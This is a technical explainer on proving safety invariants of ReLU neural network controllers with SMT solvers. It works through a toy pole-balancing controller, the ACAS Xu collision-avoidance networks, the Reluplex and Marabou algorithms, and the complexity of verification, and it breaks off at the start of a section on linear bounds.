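# Proving safety invariants of neural network controllers with SMT solvers under worst-case inputs

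## Controllers, safety properties and what a solver's answer means

A neural network controller is a neural network that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses an action. Researchers have trained such networks to steer aircraft, drive cars, move legged robots and set drug doses. Training fits a network to a finite set of examples and does not rule out a bad action on an input outside that set.

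A verification program takes a neural network, a set of inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or finds an input that breaks it. Many of these programs are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether any values of the variables in a logical formula over numbers make the formula true. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an SMT solver with direct support for neural networks and tested it on the networks in a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could verify. Much of the later research grew out of this case.

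### The network, the plant and the loop

Most of the controllers in this literature are feed-forward ReLU networks. Numbers pass through them in one direction, layer by layer. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. For a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x). In matrix form, layer i computes

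V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where W_i holds the weights, B_i the constants and V_{i−1} the values from the previous layer. The output layer usually leaves out the ReLU. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, in which case the number passes through unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case the output is 0. Once it is settled which ReLUs are active, all that remains is weighted sums of weighted sums. A ReLU network is therefore a patchwork of linear functions, and solvers exploit exactly this.

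Control engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is an aircraft or a piece of software. Equations describe how it moves. In the notation of Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the plant is x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), with x_t the state at step t and u_t the action. If a controller π picks the action, so that u_t = π(x_t), the two together form the closed loop:

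x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)).

Each action changes the next state that the controller receives as input. In a real plant, wind, friction and other factors outside the controller's control also affect that state. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) models these factors by adding an error term to each step and letting it take any value in a given set.

The plant can also be a patient, modelled by equations for how the body absorbs and clears a drug. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to set a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Too much vancomycin damages the kidneys, and each dose adds to what remains of earlier ones, so a dose that would be harmless on its own can still cause damage.

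### A loop small enough to follow by hand

Take a plant with a single number x as its state:

x' = 1.2x + u,

where x' is the next state and u the action. One can think of x as the lean of a pole that somebody is trying to keep upright. Left alone (u = 0), the lean grows by a fifth at every step, and a pole that starts at x = 1 passes x = 3 on the seventh step. The controller is a network with two ReLUs:

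u = −(ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5).

When x is between −0.5 and 0.5, the first ReLU is active, the second is inactive, and u = −x. Above 0.5, both are active and u = −0.5. Below −0.5, both are inactive and u = 0.5. The network thus computes −x clipped to [−0.5, 0.5], so it pushes against the lean, but never harder than 0.5. The starting states are those with |x| at most 1, and the safe states are those with |x| at most 3.

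If the system starts at x = 1, the action is −0.5 and the next state is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The action is −0.5 again, and the state falls to 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34. Now x is in the range where the controller outputs −x, so the next state is 0.408 − 0.34 = 0.068. From then on x' = 0.2x, so the lean shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. This run stays safe, but it is only one of infinitely many and doesn't show what happens from x = −0.83 or any other starting state.

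### Properties of the network and properties of the loop

An open-loop property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs for one decision. For example, "whenever x is positive, the action is negative" is an open-loop property of the little controller, and it is true.

The controller does not keep the pole up from every safe state. Suppose the loop is at x = 2.9, which is safe but is not a starting state. The controller pushes in the right direction as hard as it can, but the next state is 1.2 × 2.9 − 0.5 = 2.98, and the one after that is 3.076, which is unsafe. Beyond x = 2.5, the plant adds more lean in each step than the controller can remove. Inspecting the network alone would not reveal this, because the factor 1.2 belongs to the plant.

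A safety property of the whole system requires that no run of the closed loop, from any starting state, ever enters an unsafe state. The requirement is stricter if disturbances act on the plant. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) defines a system as robustly safe if it avoids the unsafe states from every starting state and under every infinite sequence of inputs, including the one an opponent with full knowledge of the controller would pick.

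An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the closed loop can reach. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no single step can leave. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) lists a third condition, that the set contains no unsafe state. If all three conditions hold, the system is safe for all time, and the proof only has to examine one step.

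### Asking for a violation

Suppose an engineer wants to show that the small controller pushes back firmly enough, meaning that the action u is at most −0.2 for every x from 0.2 to 1. The engineer can't test every x because there are infinitely many, so they write down three groups of constraints instead.

1. The network: p = ReLU(x + 0.5), q = ReLU(x − 0.5), u = −(p − q − 0.5).
2. The allowed inputs: 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1.
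3. The negation of the desired property: u > −0.2.

The solver then checks whether any values of x, p, q and u satisfy all of these constraints at once. Such values would describe an allowed input on which the network violates the property. None exist here, because the action is −x for x between 0.2 and 0.5, and −0.5 for larger x. The solver therefore returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which means the property holds.

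If the engineer tightens the requirement to an action of at most −0.3, the third line becomes u > −0.3. Now x = 0.25 with u = −0.25 satisfies every constraint, so the solver returns SAT with x = 0.25 as a counterexample. The solver finds its answers by searching through the active and inactive states of the ReLUs, and its input doesn't state that the network is a clipped −x.

*MUC-G4* (2025) writes the general form of the property as "for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where P is the condition on the inputs, f is the network and Q is the condition on its outputs. The solver looks for an x that satisfies P(x) but not Q(f(x)).

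The answer SAT can mislead newcomers because it sounds like success but means that the solver found a violation of the property. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) treat every specification as a description of a counterexample, so a property counts as proved when its specification has no solution.

An UNSAT answer covers the worst case because it means that no input in the allowed set violates the property. Even an adversary who knows every weight in the network and has unlimited computing power could not find such an input. The result also doesn't depend on how likely any input is. However, the guarantee applies only to the set that the engineer specified. The query above covers x from 0.2 to 1, so it leaves out x = 0.1, where the controller's push is only 0.1.

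No amount of testing can prove that a controller is safe for every input. Adding three ReLUs to a network can put a spike in its output on an interval one millionth wide and leave the output unchanged everywhere else. If a million test inputs are drawn at random from [−1, 1], the chance that they all miss the spike is about 61%. An adversary who can read the weights will find it at once. Katz and colleagues raise the same objection to the earlier practice of testing collision avoidance in 1.5 million simulated encounters, because the network's inputs are continuous and faulty behaviour may lie between the encounters tested. Simulation can estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary traffic, which an UNSAT answer cannot.

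### Sound and complete

A solver is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Safety depends on soundness, because an unsound solver can certify a controller that crashes. An incomplete solver can waste effort and leave true properties unproved.

The small controller shows how a method can be sound but incomplete. A quick way to bound its action is to bound each ReLU separately. For x from 0.2 to 1, the first ReLU outputs between 0.7 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5. Combining the extremes puts u between −1.0 and 0.3. This range is correct because it contains the true range, −0.5 to −0.2, but it is too loose to prove that u is at most −0.2. It is loose because the calculation ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same x and so cannot reach their extremes independently. The method can therefore only return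 "unknown", one of the three answers of the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, along with "verified" and "falsified". According to Akinwande and colleagues, leading verifiers recover completeness by splitting such a question into smaller ones until the bounds are tight enough to settle each of them.

Katz and colleagues prove that the rules of their search are sound and complete, but their program rounds its numbers to save time, so its soundness is not fully guaranteed. Completeness guarantees an answer only given enough time, and that can be a long time. The program ran out of time on 4 of the 45 collision-avoidance networks for one property, and on the only network they tested for another. A timeout gives no evidence about whether the property holds.

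A SAT answer is easier for an outsider to confirm than an UNSAT answer, because it comes with a counterexample that anyone can run through the network to see the violation. An UNSAT answer has no such example to check, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the solver.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, a family of systems that track nearby traffic and advise a manoeuvre when there is a risk of collision. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the other aircraft is called the intruder. Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or weak right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or strong right turn at 3 degrees per second.

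The designers first computed the advice in advance, by dynamic programming, and stored it as a table of scores. Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
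- the previous advisory

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table has 120 million grid points with five scores at each. It took up over 2 GB, even after thinning had shrunk it by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and they estimated that existing avionics would need a version smaller than 120 MB.

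One large network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 MB but took fifty times as long as a table lookup. The design therefore uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network runs at a time. Seven quantities describe an encounter. These two select the network, and the other five are its inputs. In the set that Katz and colleagues verified, each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Together the 45 networks take less than 3 MB.

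Compressing the table into neural networks barely changed the collision risk in simulation. Over 10 million encounters, Julian and colleagues measured a near mid-air collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000 with their final networks, against 1.472 with the table. They said that simulation results cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and pointed to Reluplex as a way to obtain that guarantee.

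Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. The third is that the network will not advise clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. The solver returned UNSAT for this property on all 42 networks they tested. The ten properties have become the field's standard benchmark. Ladner and colleagues still included them in the 2026 competition, as 186 combinations of network and property with 116 seconds for each. The original runs had taken from seconds to days.

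All ten are open-loop properties. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested whether the system prevents collisions. They added a plant, with equations for how both aircraft move, and counted a state as unsafe when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no time left before loss of vertical separation. Even under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, an ownship that obeys every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, they found encounters that begin outside the system's operating range and end in a collision. A network can satisfy the third property by advising a turn whenever an intruder is dead ahead, and its sequence of advisories can still bring the two aircraft together.

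The networks have remained a prototype. The operational system relies on lookup tables, according to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. They compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, point by point. Agreement was 92% to 99% where the table's advisory is clear of conflict, but only 57% to 70% where it is a turn. Part of the disagreement may come from a difference in tables, since theirs hold about 450 million states and the ones Julian and colleagues compressed hold 120 million. They also checked the ten properties on the tables and found that several fail, including some that Katz and colleagues had proved for the networks they tested. A proof about a network therefore does not carry over to the table that the network imitates.

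## How an SMT solver decides a question about a ReLU network

Before a solver can search for a violation, the network has to be written as a list of constraints. The weighted sums are already linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear equations and inequalities, handles well. The ReLUs are the hard part because each one has a kink, so a single linear equation can't describe it.

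### The encoding

Katz and colleagues give each ReLU p two variables. The backward-facing variable p_b is the ReLU's input, and the forward-facing variable p_f is its output. Each weighted sum becomes a linear equation that connects the forward-facing variables of one layer to a backward-facing variable of the next. The constraint p_f = max(0, p_b) relates the two variables of each ReLU.

The small controller from the previous section has two ReLUs, p and q. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that its action u is below −0.1 for every x from 0.2 to 1. The solver receives these constraints:

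- the first layer: p_b = x + 0.5 and q_b = x − 0.5
- the ReLUs: p_f = max(0, p_b) and q_f = max(0, q_b)
- the output layer: u = −p_f + q_f + 0.5
- the allowed inputs: 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1
- the negated property: u ≥ −0.1

Here the negated property is a bound on one variable, but most of the ACAS Xu properties compare several outputs. To prove that a network never advises clear of conflict in some situation, the engineer has the solver search for an input where clear of conflict has the lowest score. This takes four inequalities, one against each other advisory. Proving that a network always advises clear of conflict is more awkward, because a violation is an input where at least one of the other four advisories scores lower. The simplest approach is to run four queries, one for each of those advisories.

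General-purpose solvers have no built-in ReLU, so the engineer has to spell out its two cases. An SMT solver accepts an if-then-else: if x ≥ 0 then y = x, otherwise y = 0. A mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables may take only whole values, needs a switch z that is 0 or 1 and a large constant M:

0 ≤ y ≤ M·z and x ≤ y ≤ x + M·(1 − z).

Setting z = 1 forces y = x (the active case), and setting z = 0 forces y = 0 (the inactive case). *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out that M must exceed any value the node can take. Such an M is guaranteed to exist only if every input is bounded.

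### Why the plain encoding fails

Simplex can settle a query once every ReLU has an assumed case, but n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of cases. For one ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues found that this explosion also happens in practice, so the plain encoding works only for very small networks. Before Reluplex, the dedicated tools were not much better. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published the first attempts between 2010 and 2012. They replaced the smooth activation functions of their networks with straight-line pieces and passed the result to existing SMT solvers. This method could handle at most 20 hidden nodes.

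Most of the 2^n combinations cannot occur. In the query above, p_b lies between 0.7 and 1.5, so p is always active and only q can be in either state. More generally, a network with d inputs and at most n ReLUs in each of its ℓ − 1 hidden layers divides its input space into at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions and is linear on each (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*). For an ACAS Xu network, the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51. That is a tiny fraction of 2^300 but still far too many to check one by one, so a useful solver has to rule out large groups of combinations at once.

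### Simplex

Reluplex is simplex with extra rules for ReLUs. Simplex stores a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for each variable, along with a table of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called non-basic. The current values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds, so simplex adjusts them in search of values that satisfy both.

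An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. The solver cannot change a basic variable directly, because an equation fixes its value. It must first pivot, rearranging the equation so that the basic variable trades places with a non-basic one. The solver must choose a non-basic variable whose bounds allow it to move in the direction that brings the basic variable closer to the value it needs.

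The solver returns SAT if every value is within its bounds. It returns UNSAT if a basic variable is outside its bounds and cannot be brought within them. For example, if a basic variable is below its lower bound and every other variable in its equation is already at the bound that makes the sum as large as possible, no values can satisfy all the constraints.

### Letting ReLUs break and repairing them

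Simplex allows variables to be temporarily out of bounds. Reluplex also allows pairs to temporarily violate their ReLU, such as p_b = 0 with p_f = 0.5. To repair a pair, the solver changes either variable to match the other, and if both are basic it pivots one first. Katz and colleagues' solver fixes all bounds before it repairs any ReLU. A repair often pushes another variable out of bounds, and the solver then goes back to fixing bounds.

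They demonstrate the procedure on a network with one input x and two ReLUs. The ReLU p receives x, the ReLU q receives −x, and the output y is the sum of their outputs. By their equations, y is the absolute value of x. They describe it as identical to x, which is true for the inputs in question, from 0 to 1. The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1.

To fit the network into a tableau, the solver introduces a helper variable for each equation:

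- s1 = p_b − x
- s2 = q_b + x
- s3 = y − p_f − q_f

Each helper variable has lower and upper bounds of 0, so the original equation holds exactly when the helper is within its bounds. All variables start at 0.

| Step | x | p_b | p_f | q_b | q_f | y | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s3 is 0.5 |
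| 2. Pivot s3 with p_f, set s3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p_f is not max(0, p_b) |
| 3. Repair the pair by updating p_b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s1 is 0.5 |
| 4. Pivot s1 with x, set s1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s2 is 0.5 |
| 5. Pivot s2 with q_b, set s2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The solver returns SAT with x = 0.5. It worked backwards from the required output to an input that produces it, without having to assume that any ReLU was active or inactive. The pair q needed no repair because max(0, −0.5) is 0.

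### Splitting only when repair fails

One repair can break something that an earlier one fixed, so repairs alone may never finish. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and makes a case split once the count reaches a threshold, which Katz and colleagues set at 5 after some experimenting. One branch gives p_b a lower bound of 0, making the ReLU active, and the other gives it an upper bound of 0, making it inactive. The search must end because, in the worst case, the solver splits on every ReLU and only ordinary simplex problems remain.

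The solver settles the query about the small controller by splitting on whether q is active. Since p is always active, p_f = x + 0.5, and the output equation reduces to u = −x + q_f. If q is inactive, q_f is 0 and u = −x, which is at most −0.2 because x is at least 0.2. If q is active, q_f = x − 0.5 and u = −0.5. Neither branch allows u ≥ −0.1, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds.

The solver needed bound tightening to dismiss p without a split. For an equation v = c_1·x_1 + … + c_k·x_k, it finds the largest possible value of v by using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. It finds the smallest by making the opposite choices. If either result is tighter than the current bound on v, the solver adopts it and may then be able to tighten the bounds on other variables. If a backward-facing variable is always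 positive or always negative within its bounds, its ReLU has only one possible case, so the solver doesn't need to split on it.

Simplex programs usually tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time. In Reluplex the time is worth spending, since each ReLU removed can halve the remaining search. Katz and colleagues tightened the bounds on one variable after every pivot and across the whole tableau every few thousand pivots. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds had often fixed all the others as active or inactive.

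Tightening also exposes contradictions, where a variable's lower bound ends up above its upper bound. Conflict analysis, which Reluplex borrows from earlier SAT and SMT solvers, traces which splits caused the contradiction, so the solver doesn't have to undo splits one at a time. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth without exploring their other branches, which would all fail for the same reason.

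Another trick works only for finding violations. If the lower bound of p_b is a tiny negative number, the solver can round it up to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any violation it then finds is real, because it lies within the original bounds. An UNSAT answer to the narrowed query does not rule out a violation in the small range that the rounding removed.

### What Reluplex could do in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared their program with five existing solvers on two ACAS Xu networks. They posed eight simple queries about whether a certain output could reach a certain value, and allowed four hours per query. All eight queries were satisfiable.

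| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi (mixed-integer) | 3 of 8 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi's logs show that it was quick whenever it could avoid case splits and ran out of time whenever it could not. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' failures to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and to their slower, exact arithmetic. The comparison was small, and because every query had a solution, it didn't test whether any of the programs could prove a property.

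The ten ACAS Xu properties did test that.

| Property | Networks and answer | Total seconds | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1500 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 35 SAT | 82,419 | 284,515 |
| | 1 UNSAT | 463 | 88,388 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 UNSAT | 28,156 | 52,080 |
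| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: never clear of conflict | 42 UNSAT | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 UNSAT | 19,355 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 UNSAT | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 SAT | 40,102 | 116,697 |
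| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 UNSAT | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 UNSAT | 19,944 | 88,520 |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took about four and a half days in total. Each network took on average a little under three hours and about 37,000 splits, compared with 2^300 possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, so most of the 300 ReLUs never needed a split.

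Much of the difference in solving time between properties seems to come from the set of inputs each one covers, since all 45 networks are the same size. Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away in a narrow cone straight ahead, and took about 11 minutes per network. Property 7 covers every angle, every heading and every distance up to 60,760 feet, and the solver never finished. A large input set leaves more ReLUs unstable, meaning that they can be either active or inactive depending on the input.

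The SAT answers needed human judgement. For property 8, the counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that simulations had already suggested, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. That property was wrong because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate clear of conflict worst even when the intruder is far away.

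### Why the worst case stays exponential

Reluplex avoids most case splits in practice, but no solver is likely to avoid exponential time on every network, because finding a violation is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems where the time needed to check a proposed solution grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in the class, which most researchers think is impossible.

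Katz and colleagues argue for this by translating 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds.

The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes

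y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

If all three literals are 0, then y = 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the inner expression is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and y is exactly 1, however many literals are 1. The network's output is the sum of the clause values, and the query is whether that sum can equal the number of clauses. For example, suppose the clauses are "A or B or C", "not A or B or not C" and "not B or C or D". With B and C true, every clause value is 1 and the output is 3, so the answer is SAT.

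This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but linear constraints that allow both 0 and 1 also allow every value in between. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude those values by adding an extra piece to the network, but Sälzer and Lange showed that this piece excludes nothing. If every input is 0.5, then every literal is 0.5, every clause sums to 1.5, and every clause value is 1. The query would therefore be SAT for every formula, including contradictory ones.

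Katz and colleagues repaired this in a later version. Sälzer and Lange offer a different repair, which computes

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

for each input and requires the result to be 0. The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so the result is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that a violation is easy to check. The original argument was to guess the violating input and run it through the network, but it did not show that some violating input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active. This leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time and, if it has a solution, has a short one. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is capped, however many weights the network has.

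The problem stays NP-hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). Proving a property means showing that no violation exists, so it is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) establishes this for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. coNP-hard problems are not expected to have short proofs in general, which is consistent with the 1.5 million splits for property 1.

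*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification stays hard when a little random noise is added to the weights, so the hardness does not depend on perfectly aligned weights. The result relies on the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The proof encodes a Boolean formula as a network with a single hidden layer, using four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum output is exactly (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas where u is 0 from formulas where u is at least a tenth of m. For those formulas, the gap between the maximum outputs of safe and unsafe networks grows in proportion to m. This gap is large enough that random noise with a standard deviation of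 1/2048 on every weight changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

The theorems concern the worst network that anyone could construct, and real controllers are not built from 3-SAT clauses. As Soltanalian notes, the theorems do not show that trained controllers are usually hard to verify. They do explain why no tool guarantees that it will finish.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

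Theorists use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, to reason about how slow the best algorithm must be, because NP-completeness alone doesn't establish this. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case on formulas with n variables.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI published a refutation in October 2026, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, sets out the result. The new algorithm decides a formula with n variables and m clauses in time

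(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every constant c > 0, the running time falls below 2^(cn) once n is large enough. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found a similar algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

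Network verification is still NP-complete. The translation from 3-SAT does not depend on the hypothesis, and the new algorithm takes far more than polynomial time. Soltanalian's theorem also still holds, because it depends on a different assumption.

Some running-time bounds did lose their support. Froese and colleagues had shown that, if the hypothesis holds, going through all the linear regions of a network, in time on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d), is essentially the best possible method. Their argument relies on the belief that finding k mutually connected points in a graph takes time n^(Ω(k)), which came from the hypothesis. As Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences, so the bound may well be true, but it now needs another justification. The hypothesis is not needed for the same paper's NP-hardness results, or for its results that rule out, under other standard assumptions,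 algorithms in which the exponential part of the running time depends only on the number of inputs.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself give a faster network verifier. The translation turns formulas into networks, so a fast verifier would solve 3-SAT quickly. Using a fast 3-SAT algorithm to verify networks would require turning networks into formulas. This is possible in principle, but expressing all the arithmetic on the weights in Boolean logic would add a great many variables. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem for the same reason.

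Fortnow cites Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the result also speeds up guess-and-check computations. If the check takes T steps, the whole search takes about 2^(T/√(log T)), leaving out constants and smaller factors. Checking a guess about an ACAS Xu network means at least reading its 13,000 weights, so a rough calculation gives an exponent of at least about 3,500, compared with 300 for trying every combination of 300 ReLUs.

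The new algorithm isn't usable on real formulas either. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it only does exhaustive search until a formula has about 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

The refutation does remove one argument that fast verifiers are impossible. Sälzer and Lange's one-layer construction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m ReLUs, so a verifier whose running time grew less than exponentially in the number of ReLUs would have contradicted the hypothesis. The refutation doesn't show how to build such a verifier.

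### Marabou

Marabou, first released in 2019, began as a reimplementation of Reluplex written from scratch. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), the program still searches by case splits over linear constraints, but it no longer runs the Reluplex procedure by default.

The replacement, DeepSoI, adds up how badly the current values violate each ReLU and tries to reduce the total to zero. Reluplex repairs one broken pair at a time, even if the repair damages others, whereas DeepSoI uses the total to check whether a change helps overall. Its moves are partly random, and it provably converges to a solution if there is one. It also improves the choice of splits, because Marabou splits on the ReLU that has had the largest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex.

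Marabou 2.0 also reduces the computation needed for each split. For a ReLU y = max(0, x), it adds a helper variable a = y − x at the start, which can never be negative. The active case is then a ≤ 0 and the inactive case is y ≤ 0. Both only change a bound, so the solver never has to add an equation and rebuild the tableau, or store a copy of the tableau to return to later. This cut the running time of the simplex component by more than half.

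Reluplex treated the network as a flat list of equations. Marabou 2.0 reconstructs the layers from that list and calculates bounds layer by layer each time the search reaches a new state. The tighter bounds show that some ReLUs are always active or always inactive, so the solver doesn't have to split on them.

The solver can also spread a query over several processors. One mode divides the query into parts. By default, it splits the input ranges if the network has ten inputs or fewer, as the ACAS Xu networks do with five, and splits on ReLUs otherwise. In the other mode, every processor works on the whole query with a different random seed, and the first to finish decides it.

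The first version of Marabou supported only ReLU and max. Marabou 2.0 accepts more than ten kinds of non-linear function, including the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh. It bounds these above and below with straight lines and tightens the bounds where they are too loose. It can also output a proof of an UNSAT answer, though not in every mode.

On 745 queries from four applications, each run on one processor core, Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version for 428 queries and at least ten times as fast for 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. Marabou has also been used to check whether users of Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computing clusters, can get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need. It proved that they cannot for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found counterexamples for some of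 the others.

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou came second overall and first among the tools that run without graphics processors. When Wu and colleagues wrote, they still planned to add support for graphics processors and were still adding clause learning, a technique long standard in SAT solvers. A solver with clause learning records the combination of cases behind each contradiction and never tries that combination again, in any branch. Reluplex uses conflict analysis only to determine how far to back up.

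*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses the original Reluplex, applying it to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Reluplex cannot process the image-filtering layers at the front, so the method runs it only on the fully connected layers at the end, which receive a list of features extracted from the image. For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.2 in any feature alters the classification. When changes of up to 0.3 were allowed, it found one that makes the network classify the 6 as a 5. A second procedure then tries to construct an image that has the altered features, and discards the counterexample as spurious if none exists. The proof at 0.2 also applies to features, so it does not directly show how much the pixels can change without altering the classification.

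## Bounding many inputs at once, and the size of network that can be checked

Reluplex searches through cases and uses bounds to skip some of them. The leading verifiers in 2026 instead bound the whole network first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose to determine whether the property holds.

In bound propagation, a verifier uses the limits on the inputs to compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on the values in every layer, up to the output. One pass covers every input in the set. If every output within the computed limits satisfies the property, the pass proves the property without any case splits.

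### Intervals

The simplest version computes an interval for each node. We return to the small controller, now over all its starting states, x from −1 to 1. Let p = ReLU(x + 0.5) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5). The clipped value is c = p − q − 0.5, and the action is −c. The true range of c is −0.5 to 0.5.

The input of p runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so p lies between 0 and 1.5. The input of q runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so q lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest c that these intervals allow is 1.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1, twice the true maximum. As before, the bound is loose because the calculation ignores that p and q depend on the same x. In a deep network, each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide, so the error tends to grow with each layer.

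### Straight lines instead of intervals

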